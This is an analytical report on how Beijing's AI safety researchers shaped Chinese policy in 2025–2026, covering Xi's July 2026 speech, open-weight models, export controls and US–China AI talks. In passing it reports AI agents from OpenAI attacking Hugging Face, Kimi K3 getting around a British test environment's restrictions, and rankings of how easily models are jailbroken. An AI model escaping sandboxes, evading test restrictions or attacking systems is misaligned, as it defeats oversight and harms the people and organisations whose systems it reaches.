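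Other visitors to the conference also disagreed. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Paul Triolo calls Xi's safety remarks "groundbreaking" and says a leading AI safety researcher joked that they "could have been written by me". Alvin Wang Graylin, in the same collection, had spoken to people close to the regulators, who still used "safety" to mean security and control of information. He expected proposals about loss of control to make no progress with them, and thought cooperation against criminals' use of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons had better prospects. Kristy Loke read the speech mainly as a commitment to openness. Graylin's account is the most useful check on the others, because officials who think of safety as information control would be carrying out whatever Xi wanted.

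### Why the language changed

The progress of Chinese AI fits the timing best. ChinaTalk thinks the success of DeepSeek, whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, explains why the Politburo studied AI that April. Moonshot released Kimi K3 just before the 2026 conference. China's progress also helps explain why the leaders paid little attention to similar warnings in 2019 and 2021, when a dangerous Chinese model was hard to imagine. Events abroad are a weaker explanation for the July speech itself, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents only around the time of the conference.

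People in the industry complicate this account. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that American companies were debating, and said developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks" (The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026)). DeepSeek's founder and his colleagues did warn in a recent paper that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". But Graylin found that loss of control was largely absent from the priorities of Chinese laboratories, which treated safety as a matter of following the rules. If most developers weren't worried, the leaders' concern probably came from somewhere else, possibly from the researchers or the foreign debate.

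The wish to lead global governance explains much of the speech, and Xi devoted more words to global governance than to either growth or safety. China and its partners had signed the founding agreement of WAICO, the new AI cooperation organisation, the day before. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, saw Xi's attendance as a sign that Beijing was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Sixth Tone, in *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China’s AI Industry Is Growing Up*, that China was "positioning itself as an architect of multilateral AI governance".

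Diplomacy does much less to explain the phrase "loss of control". Xi first spoke of technology out of control at a closed Politburo meeting, and the party printed the remarks for its own officials. The diplomats then left loss of control out of their summary for foreigners. It is also not the subject WAICO's likely members most want to hear about. In the more than 1,500 submissions to a United Nations meeting on AI in Geneva that July, governments gave priority to building their own capacity, while most non-governmental groups put safety first, according to Graylin.

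The researchers raised loss of control years before Xi did, they had made the idea respectable in China, and Xi has publicly praised one of them. These are good reasons to think they contributed. But nobody has documented that any of them advised on the speech, and the joke that a safety researcher could have written it shows only that the researcher agreed with it. Most likely, Chinese models became good enough for the leaders to care at a time when the researchers' vocabulary was already available in official texts. If nobody in Beijing had been talking about loss of control, Xi might well have gone no further than "safe, reliable and controllable".

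### After the speech

A leader's remarks can later become policy. ChinaTalk points to the industry ministry's 2021 blockchain guidance, which quoted what Xi had said at a 2019 study session. Officials could similarly cite the July speech to justify a test of whether a model resists its operators.

As far as the public record shows, nothing so specific had followed by November 2026. The mandatory standard for AI agents, which officials are still drafting, comes closest to the tighter regulation Schaefer expected, though it isn't clear that the speech prompted it. No ministry is known to have required companies to test models for dangerous capabilities before release.

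Xi himself went back to more general language. In Washington in September he spoke of keeping AI under human control. In November he opened the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen with a call to "deepen cooperation in the digital economy and artificial intelligence". AFP's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* reported the call as part of an appeal for growth and free trade, and Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* noted that Xi gave no details.

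The one more concrete statement from Shenzhen came from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that this was missing from every written statement after the talks. Even if both governments honour the agreement, it would apply to their armed forces and not to the companies that develop the models.

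## Open-weight models and the calls to slow down, 2025–2026

Xi's July 2026 warning about loss of control did not require Chinese companies to give anything up. In two other disputes of 2025 and 2026, caution would have put China at a disadvantage. The first was over open-weight models. Chinese laboratories let anyone download many of their best models, which has won them users around the world, and a safety rule against this would lose them that advantage. The second was over American laboratories' calls for slower development, when China is behind and wants to catch up. If the Beijing researchers can change policy even when caution has such disadvantages, there should be evidence of it in these disputes.

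### The argument over open weights

An AI model's weights are the numbers a developer sets by training it. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's permission and train it further. Like TC260's framework, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how to release open-weight models, stresses that developers lose control of a model and its safeguards once they release it. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can at least cut off a customer who seems to be planning an attack. The report recommends that developers release weights only when they have credible evidence that they can reduce the risks, but it does not call for a ban.

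Some of the feared misuse has happened. The International AI Safety Report had warned that open releases would probably help even moderately skilled people carry out cyberattacks, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The crimes were ordinary in scale, and the hackers might have managed them with other tools.

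Fu Ying defended open AI models in Paris in February 2025, on a panel with Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report. According to the BBC, she argued that they give people a better chance of finding and solving problems, and that the secrecy of the big technology companies makes people nervous. Bengio replied that openness also leaves the technology available to criminals, but conceded that outsiders could spot problems more easily in DeepSeek's model than in ChatGPT.

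Fu's argument works well for faults a developer can fix in the next version, such as bias or a hidden backdoor, but badly for a model that can help someone make a pathogen, because finding the problem doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Her position also suited China, since DeepSeek had become famous the month before by giving away a model that rivalled closed American ones.

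Concordia AI has mostly contributed measurements to this debate. Its risk monitor compares 47 advanced models. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast host's account of a visit, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are the hardest to break, and that Chinese models are easier to break than Google's or xAI's. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the models it tracked, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Better safeguards are less reassuring in open models because users can remove them.

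Concordia publishes these unflattering comparisons from Beijing, in Chinese and English, without apparent difficulty. It also put open weights on the agenda of its July 2026 forum in Shanghai, where Bengio and Xue Lan spoke, and in September it published an analysis titled "China is open-sourcing its best AI models. Is that safe?" Public discussion of whether open releases are safe is therefore permitted, but none of the six researchers is known to have publicly asked the government to restrict them.

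### Xi's support for openness

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (weights). Within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding ranking. The next day Xi told the World AI Conference to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Two days after that, Alibaba announced that its Qwen 3.8 model would be open, although the previous version had been closed.

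Xi's slogan was "open source and openness" (开源开放), which is broader than open weights and dates from China's 2017 AI plan, as AI Under Heaven, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, points out. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, adds that openness was only one of Xi's four "views" and that the next was about risk and control. He reads the speech as evidence that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

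Openness has large benefits. After ChatGPT appeared, many Chinese laboratories built their first models on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Developers in other countries now build on Chinese models. About 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face start from a Chinese one, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. Kendra Schaefer, writing for DigiChina, called this a once-in-a-generation chance to make the world depend on Chinese technology. She also thought the rising cost of training could push companies to close their models whatever the government wants.

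Webster infers that officials found the risks of DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 acceptable, because they could have stopped either model and did not. He doubts that they fear dissidents using open models, because reaching many people online in China requires verified identities on closely monitored platforms. Hacking worries them more, but a joint American and British government analysis rated the leading Chinese models significantly behind the best American ones at offensive hacking, although Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such operations. If biological weapons became the concern, officials could require developers to remove dangerous data from training and still permit open releases.

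Several Chinese experts also told Webster that China can be patient because its models are roughly six months behind American ones. They reasoned that the Americans should meet any extraordinary danger first, which would give China time to react. Yet in August, the month Webster's article appeared, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British test environment, so a Chinese model can cause trouble before any warning arrives from America. Six months is also a short time to design a test and make companies pass it.

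China already has a testing system that could include such a test. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Sheehan recalls that some companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out the generative AI rules. Companies still submit a battery of tests, mostly on political and social content, and regulators could add hacking to it. The conversation was about how Beijing would react to a Chinese equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos, a model that found long-hidden software flaws and that the company at first gave only to organisations it trusted. A co-founder of Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.AI, predicted that China would have an equivalent by the end of 2026.

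### The export controls of October 2026

Closed-door talks about restricting foreign access to China's best models began in June 2026, a month before Xi praised openness. The Commerce Ministry led the talks, which also involved the planning commission and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026). The only outside proposal it mentions came from a roundtable of legal scholars. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

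On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sorts the AI items by whether they mainly protect intellectual property or state security:

| Technology | Proposed rule | Main purpose, in ChinaTalk's view |
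|---|---|---|
| Frontier models: weights, source code, training methods | Licence | Intellectual property |
| AI chip designs and large computing clusters | Licence | Intellectual property |
| AI agents | Ban for the most sensitive uses; licence for other leading agents | Both |
| Tools that detect AI-generated content | Ban or licence, depending on the tool | Both |
| Models trained on sensitive data | Ban for "core data"; licence for "important data" | State security |
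| AI that writes malicious code and evades defences | Ban | State security |
| Speech and translation tools for languages spoken in China | Licence | State security |

A model counts as "frontier" if it used at least 10²⁶ computing operations in training, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on some recognised measure. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the computing threshold, and the largest have used about a fifth of that. Four, including Kimi K3, have passed the parameter threshold.

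The controls are looser for open releases. They do not cover technology that is already public, and exports of open-source AI would qualify for an automatic licence. Colville notes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that such a licence usually takes ten working days for ordinary goods, but that no procedure yet exists for technology. He thinks the government's priority is "monitoring, rather than obstructing". The government would still gain the power to delay or block a release. In a 29 October headline, Concordia described the controls as "not the end of open weight".

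Public comments closed on 15 November. Five days later Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, described the scope of the final controls as unsettled. But one part has applied since 16 October, requiring companies to register any export of the 40 technologies, including exports already under way.

### Safety or leakage?

The government gave safety as its reason. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson cited the risk that "non-state actors" could use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and said the controls would help ensure that AI remains under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The science ministry's committee used the same phrase in its 2021 norms. The computing threshold also matches the figure in two earlier safety measures, President Biden's 2023 order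 on AI and California's law on frontier models.

The details fit a fear of leakage better. Safety performance is one of the measures the ministry lists, so a model could need a licence for being among the ten best in the world at safety. That makes sense as a way to keep valuable know-how at home, but not as protection against dangerous models. The ban on exporting certain deepfake-detection tools would similarly deny foreigners a means of defence.

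Officials had also been worrying about leaks for months. Reuters reported in the summer that they were discussing whether to make the leak or theft of Chinese AI technology an offence under the national security law, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain*. A change to foreign ownership is one trigger for registration. ChinaTalk connects this to Manus, a start-up that moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review reversed the deal.

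The ban on attack tools is the strongest evidence for a safety motive. Colville's summary of it mentions AI that escapes "sandboxes" (isolated test environments) and copies itself, which sounds like what the researchers call loss of control. But the other items in the same entry are malicious code and ways of evading security software, and ordinary computer viruses also try to escape sandboxes and replicate. The drafters were probably trying to protect Chinese networks from people using such tools as weapons. Colville's list does not mention models that help people make biological weapons.

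Two of the exemptions are harder to classify. Foreigners may go on using Chinese models through the developers' servers without a licence, which suits both motives because developers can monitor use and customers never see the weights. Automatic licences for open releases suit neither motive, because publishing the weights gives away some of the know-how and makes misuse impossible to stop. The government accepted more of both risks, apparently because it wanted the world to keep building on Chinese models.

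ChinaTalk cautions against separating the two motives, because Xi said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. The distinction still matters for judging the researchers' influence. The controls do not require developers to test whether a model obeys its operators, and they do not apply to models that companies use only inside China. No safety researcher appears in the published accounts of the drafting. The science ministry's signature is a possible link, since Zeng Yi and Xue have sat on its AI committee, but nobody has reported that the ministry consulted them.

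### What companies held back

Companies changed their open models anyway. On 24 October Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed data about hacking from the model's training. The model scored 81% on the company's own hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures, according to The Business Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody has independently checked these figures. Moonshot still planned to publish the weights by 4 November.

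Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a more specific limit than any Chinese regulator has set on open models, but it rises as American models get better at hacking, so Moonshot can then release models that are better at it too. K3.1 Pro already outperforms its predecessor.

Ding and Anderson present such steps as following a series of government signals. Tencent reduced hacking functions in its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship. But Moonshot's announcement came only eight days after the draft controls, so the company must have chosen its training data earlier, perhaps during the closed-door talks or after the British test. Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, Z.AI reviewed the model and warned organisations about weaknesses in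 their systems. Alibaba may want to earn more from its best model. Webster explains an earlier closed version of Qwen this way, since Alibaba rents out the servers on which customers run its models.

The method draws partly on safety research, where filtering dangerous material out of training data is a standard proposal. TC260's framework had recommended it for weapons knowledge in 2025. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI employee (not Andrew Yao, the Tsinghua scientist), said in November that models would soon be able to do real harm with biology as well as hacking. His remark suggests that the concern has spread within industry beyond the Beijing group.

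### Beijing's answer to "pacing the frontier"

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay asking AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. The US and Chinese governments refused.

Amodei had made it easy for Beijing to object. He wrote that slowing down in democracies "will be limited by the lead" of American companies over authoritarian states, and that democracies should keep that lead as large as possible. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. If only American companies had slowed down, China could have caught up. But Amodei also wanted chip restrictions that would slow China, so for a Chinese official the plan was hard to tell apart from containment.

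Chinese officials and state media attacked this part of the argument. Mint reported that China had dismissed the American warnings as "fearmongering", without naming the official who used the word. Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" would make it harder for countries to regulate AI together. China Daily called Amodei's suggestion a "self-serving bid for profit", and Global Times called his plan to contain China an "unrealistic delusion".

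Global Times went further on 16 September. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, cited Chinese experts who thought Amodei and his American opponents were both trying to contain China. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, had rejected a moratorium because China would gain from it, while Amodei wanted to slow down without losing the lead.

In these statements, officials do not deny that AI is dangerous, and Guo cited TC260's new framework the same week. Schaefer concludes that China accepts that AI is risky but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem, which is a fair reading of the official statements. A government can hold this position for years without stopping anyone from adding to the risk.

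### Chen Yixin's essay

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published the government's most alarming statement of that week. His essay, which called for tighter government oversight of AI, appeared in the CAC's magazine on 13 September. Amodei's essay had appeared only one day earlier, so Chen almost certainly wrote his before Amodei's came out.

The dangers Chen described come mainly from foreigners and criminals who use AI against China. Foreign forces could spread fake videos and recordings of senior officials to confuse the public and weaken its trust. AI makes hacking cheaper, and he named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as sources of new risk. Foreign intelligence agencies could use AI to spy on the government, the armed forces and companies on a large scale. He also discussed military uses, with the American and Israeli war against Iran as his example.

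Mint observes that Chen focused more on political security than on whether advanced AI might escape human control. His ministry investigates spies and subversion, so this emphasis is unsurprising. But his position gives his list more weight inside the government than a professor's would have. The list also resembles the export controls published five weeks later, which cover attack tools and models trained on core data. The controls can't have originated in the essay, because officials had been discussing them since June. More likely, both reflect what the security services already wanted.

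Chen's approach is a problem for researchers who fear loss of control. A stronger Chinese model and better defences are the remedy for a foreign model in hostile hands, but if nobody can reliably control very capable models, a stronger Chinese model adds to the threat. Both threats can exist at once, but a government that acts on the first will speed up AI development.

### What the researchers said about pace

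Zeng Yi, Andrew Yao and BAAI's leaders are not known to have taken a public position on Amodei's proposal in September. Their institutions, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Tsinghua and BAAI, all depend on the state, and state media had just described the proposal as a plot against China, so agreeing with it would have been risky. Their silence is therefore poor evidence of what they think, but it does show the limits of their role, since public advocates who were free to speak would have had good reason to do so.

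Several of Beijing's AI safety researchers had supported limits on AI before these became a point of dispute between China and the United States. Zeng signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and Yao, Xue, Fu and Brian Tse signed the Shanghai statement of July 2025. In November 2025, Zeng's group proposed emergency powers to suspend dangerous research. Those documents called for all countries to act together, which was easier to support from Beijing than a plan designed to preserve an American lead.

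Some of the difference may come from how the two communities see the technology. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Tse, the host summarised Tse's view that Chinese developers think less about when AI will match people or begin improving itself, and more about practical applications. On that view, a call to slow frontier development addresses a concern that Chinese companies were not focused on.

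On 2 December Tsinghua and universities in Hong Kong and Singapore held a forum where the panel reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help. Amodei had already proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. At the forum, Gao Wen, the former Politburo lecturer, said that development came first. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as opposing restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another".

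Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told the forum that evidence and the market should set the pace, rather than powerful people with an interest in the outcome. He cited civil aviation as an industry with strict safety rules and steady innovation, and wanted companies to be required to report incidents. However, airlines fly aircraft that regulators have already certified, and China has no comparable certificate for frontier models.

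Xue moderated the session, and his reported remarks differ from the headlines about Chinese experts rejecting a slowdown. According to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays the South China Morning Post, he warned that developers of the most advanced systems might be unable to tell that a model was about to exceed its limits. If so, a rule like Gao's, which restricts only systems that exceed their design limits, could take effect too late. Xue did not draw that conclusion in the published account, and he did not endorse a slowdown.

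### The talks between China and the United States

The researchers have long argued for talks with foreign governments. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May Guo confirmed that China and the United States would launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wanted a "protocol" to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors.

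Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at Fu's centre at Tsinghua, commented on the plan to the news agency AFP. He expected a broader agenda than in 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. He suggested that the two countries exchange experience on matters such as youth employment and keep the dispute over chip exports in separate meetings. Sun was speaking as an outside analyst, and his example did not concern catastrophic risk.

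Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, gave the clearest argument for including technical experts in US–China talks. He expects no binding agreement soon, but each side could still make its own systems safer by learning how the other tests for dangerous abilities, such as designing a pathogen or evading an operator's control. The talks would also help show whether a delegation had worked on a risk, because that experience is hard to fake. Someone from CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory might be able to demonstrate it, but an official reading from a brief could not. Sheehan would leave less sensitive subjects to meetings of non-governmental experts, such as those Fu's centre has held for years.

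The September summit in Washington led to plans for AI talks starting in November and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The Americans called the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Bessent said they could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Beijing's AI safety researchers work on these subjects, but here an American raised them. In a statement on 28 September, Guo spoke of respect, fairness and a central role for the UN, and used the plainer term "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue".

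On 10 November, a week before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) has the fullest account of his remarks. After the leaders met, Bessent reported the understanding they had reached about military decisions. But he did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, who seems to be his Chinese counterpart. In early December the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear.

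On the public record, China's side of the talks consists of Xi, the Foreign Ministry and He, an economic policymaker who also handles trade with the United States. Because He has that role and Bessent runs the US Treasury, AI is one item on an agenda that includes tariffs and farm purchases. Neither government is known to have published a list of delegates. The researchers could be preparing briefs for He's staff, and Fu's long career in the Foreign Ministry would make her an obvious person to ask. Publicly, they have only been seen analysing the talks from outside, in newsletters and on panels.

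At the Hong Kong forum, Gong said the two countries should agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Without that agreement, each government would probably use the incident channel to report only what it chose to admit. Schaefer thinks Beijing would respond to a major security incident as it did to COVID-19, by withholding information about what had happened.

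## How outside analysts judge the researchers' influence

Analysts outside China disagree about the researchers' influence, partly because they ask different questions. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, mostly asks whether the scientists' worries have reached senior officials. Alex Colville, who wrote for the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese state media, asks whether officials mean the same thing by "safety" as the scientists do. Both could have a point, since an official could worry about runaway AI and still spend most of their time on censorship.

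| Source | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sheehan, August 2024 | Concern began among elite scientists and is gaining ground with top policymakers | Research papers, public statements, official texts and the order in which they appeared |
| China Media Project, July 2025 | Party goals constrain scientists and companies, and talk of convergence misreads *anquan* | A CAC standard, sample test questions and three chatbots' answers |
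| Geopolitechs, September 2025 | Academic debate seems to have limited influence on policymaking | No examples |
| AI Frontiers, October 2025 | Eminent people, but few resources and little action at home | The Carnegie study of CnAISDA |
| Loke, August 2026 | Beijing regulates AI while promoting it, and its fears overlap with Western ones | Xi's July speech and the 2023 rules |

### From scientists to senior officials

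Sheehan dates the first public concern to about 2020, when a few prominent computer scientists and policy advisers began to discuss severe risks. Such statements became more common after ChatGPT appeared, and official language then became clearer. He also explains why scientists might carry weight. Company executives dominate debates on AI policy in the United States, but Chinese executives are less eager and less able to shape public debate. Academics therefore tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them when they write policy.

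In a paper first released in October 2023, Yao, Xue and foreign colleagues called on large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Yao then joined the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines for AI development. Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu, signed that proposal, and two months later Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul summit's safety commitments. This sequence suggests that the researchers had some influence over at least one company, although no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments by October 2025.

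Sheehan inferred the researchers' influence from texts and timing. A month after his article appeared, Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, asked him what party leaders understand about AI. "We don't really know," Sheehan replied. He said outsiders had to infer from circumstantial evidence whether Yao's messages reached them, but he would not be surprised if Yao had spoken at a Politburo study session. The Politburo has held two relevant sessions since then, both with other lecturers.

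A better argument in the same interview is about where the concern first appeared. Before ChatGPT, Sheehan said, the science ministry was the only part of the government that referred to losing human control of AI. Xue and Zeng had committee seats at that ministry. If officials had picked up the idea from foreign writing alone, it could just as easily have appeared first at the CAC, which was writing the AI rules. However, the ministry's best-known reference is the clause on human control in the 2021 norms, which is ambiguous.

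Sheehan's wider research, as summarised by AI Frontiers, shows that academics, journalists and corporate researchers all digest foreign debates and feed them into the regulatory process, so the Beijing group is one channel among many. The same article suggests that contributors to Chinese technology outlets such as AI Era and Synced may have significant influence over policymakers. If so, a loss-of-control clause could reach a drafter through a news site rather than through the Beijing group.

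He has also helped to develop a rival explanation. Singer and Sheehan describe a cycle in which leaders relax control over AI when they feel technologically behind. The cycle explains the weakening of the 2023 chatbot rules well, but not why the Third Plenum called for AI safety supervision in July 2024, when Chinese models still trailed American ones and leaders were anxious about it. Possible explanations for that call include the scientists' warnings and the party's emergency planning.

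The claim that safety is "gaining some traction" is hard to disprove, because almost any official mention of safety supports it. But in 2024 Sheehan also named stronger signs to watch for. China might create or strengthen institutions for frontier safety, or write those institutions' tests into regulations that developers must follow. The strongest sign would be a body comparable to the British and American AI safety institutes. CnAISDA appeared six months later, but without staff or tests of its own, and regulators still don't require tests for dangerous capabilities. Official language, however, has moved a long way in the direction he described.

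Drawing partly on conversations, Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) report in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that some influential members of China's AI policy community are increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in slowing development as one response. They say Chinese technical and policy experts are more generally sceptical, but distinguish this scepticism from the flat rejection in state media.

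The sequence of events in 2026 gives Sheehan and Zhuang some support. In June and July, Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies said that safety might require slowing AI development. Mainstream Chinese media covered these statements, but officials did not respond. The denunciations began only after Dario Amodei's September essay, so officials probably objected more to his view of China than to a slower pace. But Sheehan and Zhuang do not name their interviewees, and experts who talk to an American think tank are likely to be more open to foreign ideas than officials who don't.

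### Whether "safety" means the same thing

In a July 2025 article for the China Media Project, Colville challenged Sheehan and others who saw Chinese and Western views converging. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had written that China "cares about the same safety risks as us". Scott Singer had found a "surprising consensus" in the safety commitments that Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Colville thought the word *anquan* was misleading them. In his view, the party wants AI as a source of national strength, which limits what companies and scientists can do, and its idea of safe AI includes political control that freer societies would consider unsafe.

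He looked at the standard behind the CAC's approval process, which the regulator released in final form in March 2025. Companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. A set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as undermining national unity.

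Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models offered no programmes, only assurances that the government protects ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model named some programmes but also promoted official ones.

Ten of the 17 companies that signed the safety commitments had contributed to the standard. Two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan had also contributed to it. Colville concluded that when the companies promised "AI safety," they probably meant mainly the party's version of it.

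His evidence about companies is strong. The written standard, which took effect that November, shows what a company must do to launch a product, although the test of three chatbots used only a handful of questions. His evidence about scientists is weaker because he does not identify a researcher whom the party stopped from saying or publishing something. The two scientists' names are also evidence for both sides, because a safety expert who helps write a censorship standard gains a working relationship with the officials who write AI rules.

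Two months after Colville's article, TC260 released version 2.0 of its framework, and its appendix on trustworthy AI put loss of control first. The appendix is evidence against the view that official "safety" means only political control. Colville had made the narrower claim that political control came first, and the rules that bind companies still support him. Sheehan and Singer agree with him on this. The main disagreement is over how much weight to give documents that companies may ignore.

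Sheehan and Singer also suggest why the two kinds of safety might go together. They list among the party's fears that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's". Because the party insists on control, it has its own reason to worry about this. That makes the official concern more believable, but it also makes the researchers less necessary to explain it.

Colville has since moved to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that the Australian government set up and helps to fund, and his judgement has shifted a little. On 30 September 2026 Zeng Yi published an article in *Study Times*, a newspaper that the Central Party School produces to educate officials at all levels. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Zeng argued nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until it is guaranteed to be controllable. Zeng wrote that AI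 could cause a disaster comparable to Chernobyl and that officials should prepare before a crisis. He also wanted people to stay involved whenever AI systems improve themselves, and countries to agree on red lines.

Colville concluded that the party hierarchy is "perhaps" now taking catastrophic risk more seriously. Zeng's article counts against the view that the researchers mainly speak to foreigners, since Zeng was addressing Chinese officials, in Chinese, in a party newspaper. The editors printed it about two weeks after state media had attacked Amodei's call to slow down. The article also conflicts with the plans of at least one leading Chinese company, Zhipu, whose goal, according to its own Tang Jie, is superintelligence and AI that improves itself.

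Officials do not have to act on Zeng's advice, because an article in a party newspaper is not an instruction. Colville also thinks many of the ideas will be new to them. Zeng had put superintelligence into the Beijing AI Principles in 2019, so if ordinary officials were first encountering the subject seven years later, the researchers' warnings had not reached far down the hierarchy.

### Plenty of activity, few obligations

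The newsletter Geopolitechs said, in a short and hedged remark, that academic debates have limited influence on policy, but it gave no examples. It was discussing how the government had grown more cautious after a wave of enthusiasm for making AI policy, and the remark applied to everyone who writes about AI governance, including law professors.

The unfinished AI Law supports this view, since none of the scholars' drafts has become a bill. The generative AI rules are evidence against it, since the CAC adopted the scholars' proposed limit on security assessments, but that was in 2023, before the calmer period the newsletter described. The newsletter also made its observation while introducing a framework that universities and research institutes had helped to write. The observation probably holds for academics who argue in public and hope that officials are listening, but it applies less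 well to the experts whom TC260 invites to draft.

Singer, Elmgren and Guest made the most testable claim, in their AI Frontiers article of October 2025. They thought CnAISDA could be the start of something important, but judged frontier safety a secondary priority for the government, behind development and growth. They said the test was whether CnAISDA could anchor a shift across the Chinese system from talking about frontier risks to reducing them. They would have seen a bigger domestic role for CnAISDA as evidence that the leadership was focusing on the problem. A year later CnAISDA had no such role, so their doubts have held up.

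Some of CnAISDA's leaders have gained formal positions elsewhere. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs an official group that first met on 31 March 2026, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. His vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response centre, a Ministry of Public Security research institute and a state body that evaluates information technology security. CnAISDA also lists the CAICT vice-chair, Wei Kai, as one of its leaders. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

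Zhou's appointment is one of the few known cases of a scientist who talks about frontier risk leading a group that includes the police and the cybersecurity authorities. But he also runs a Shanghai laboratory that trains and tests models, and officials may have chosen him for that technical ability. His appointment doesn't show that anyone in Beijing persuaded them of anything.

Paul Triolo's contribution to Graylin and colleagues' collection gives the Beijing group more credit. In his view, Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the testing systems, while Tsinghua and Zeng's institute work out which risks to test for and why. Zeng's group has produced ForesightSafety Bench, a set of tests for catastrophic risks and risks from autonomous agents, among others. On this account, the researchers could influence policy by setting the agenda for testing, even if they never sat on a drafting committee.

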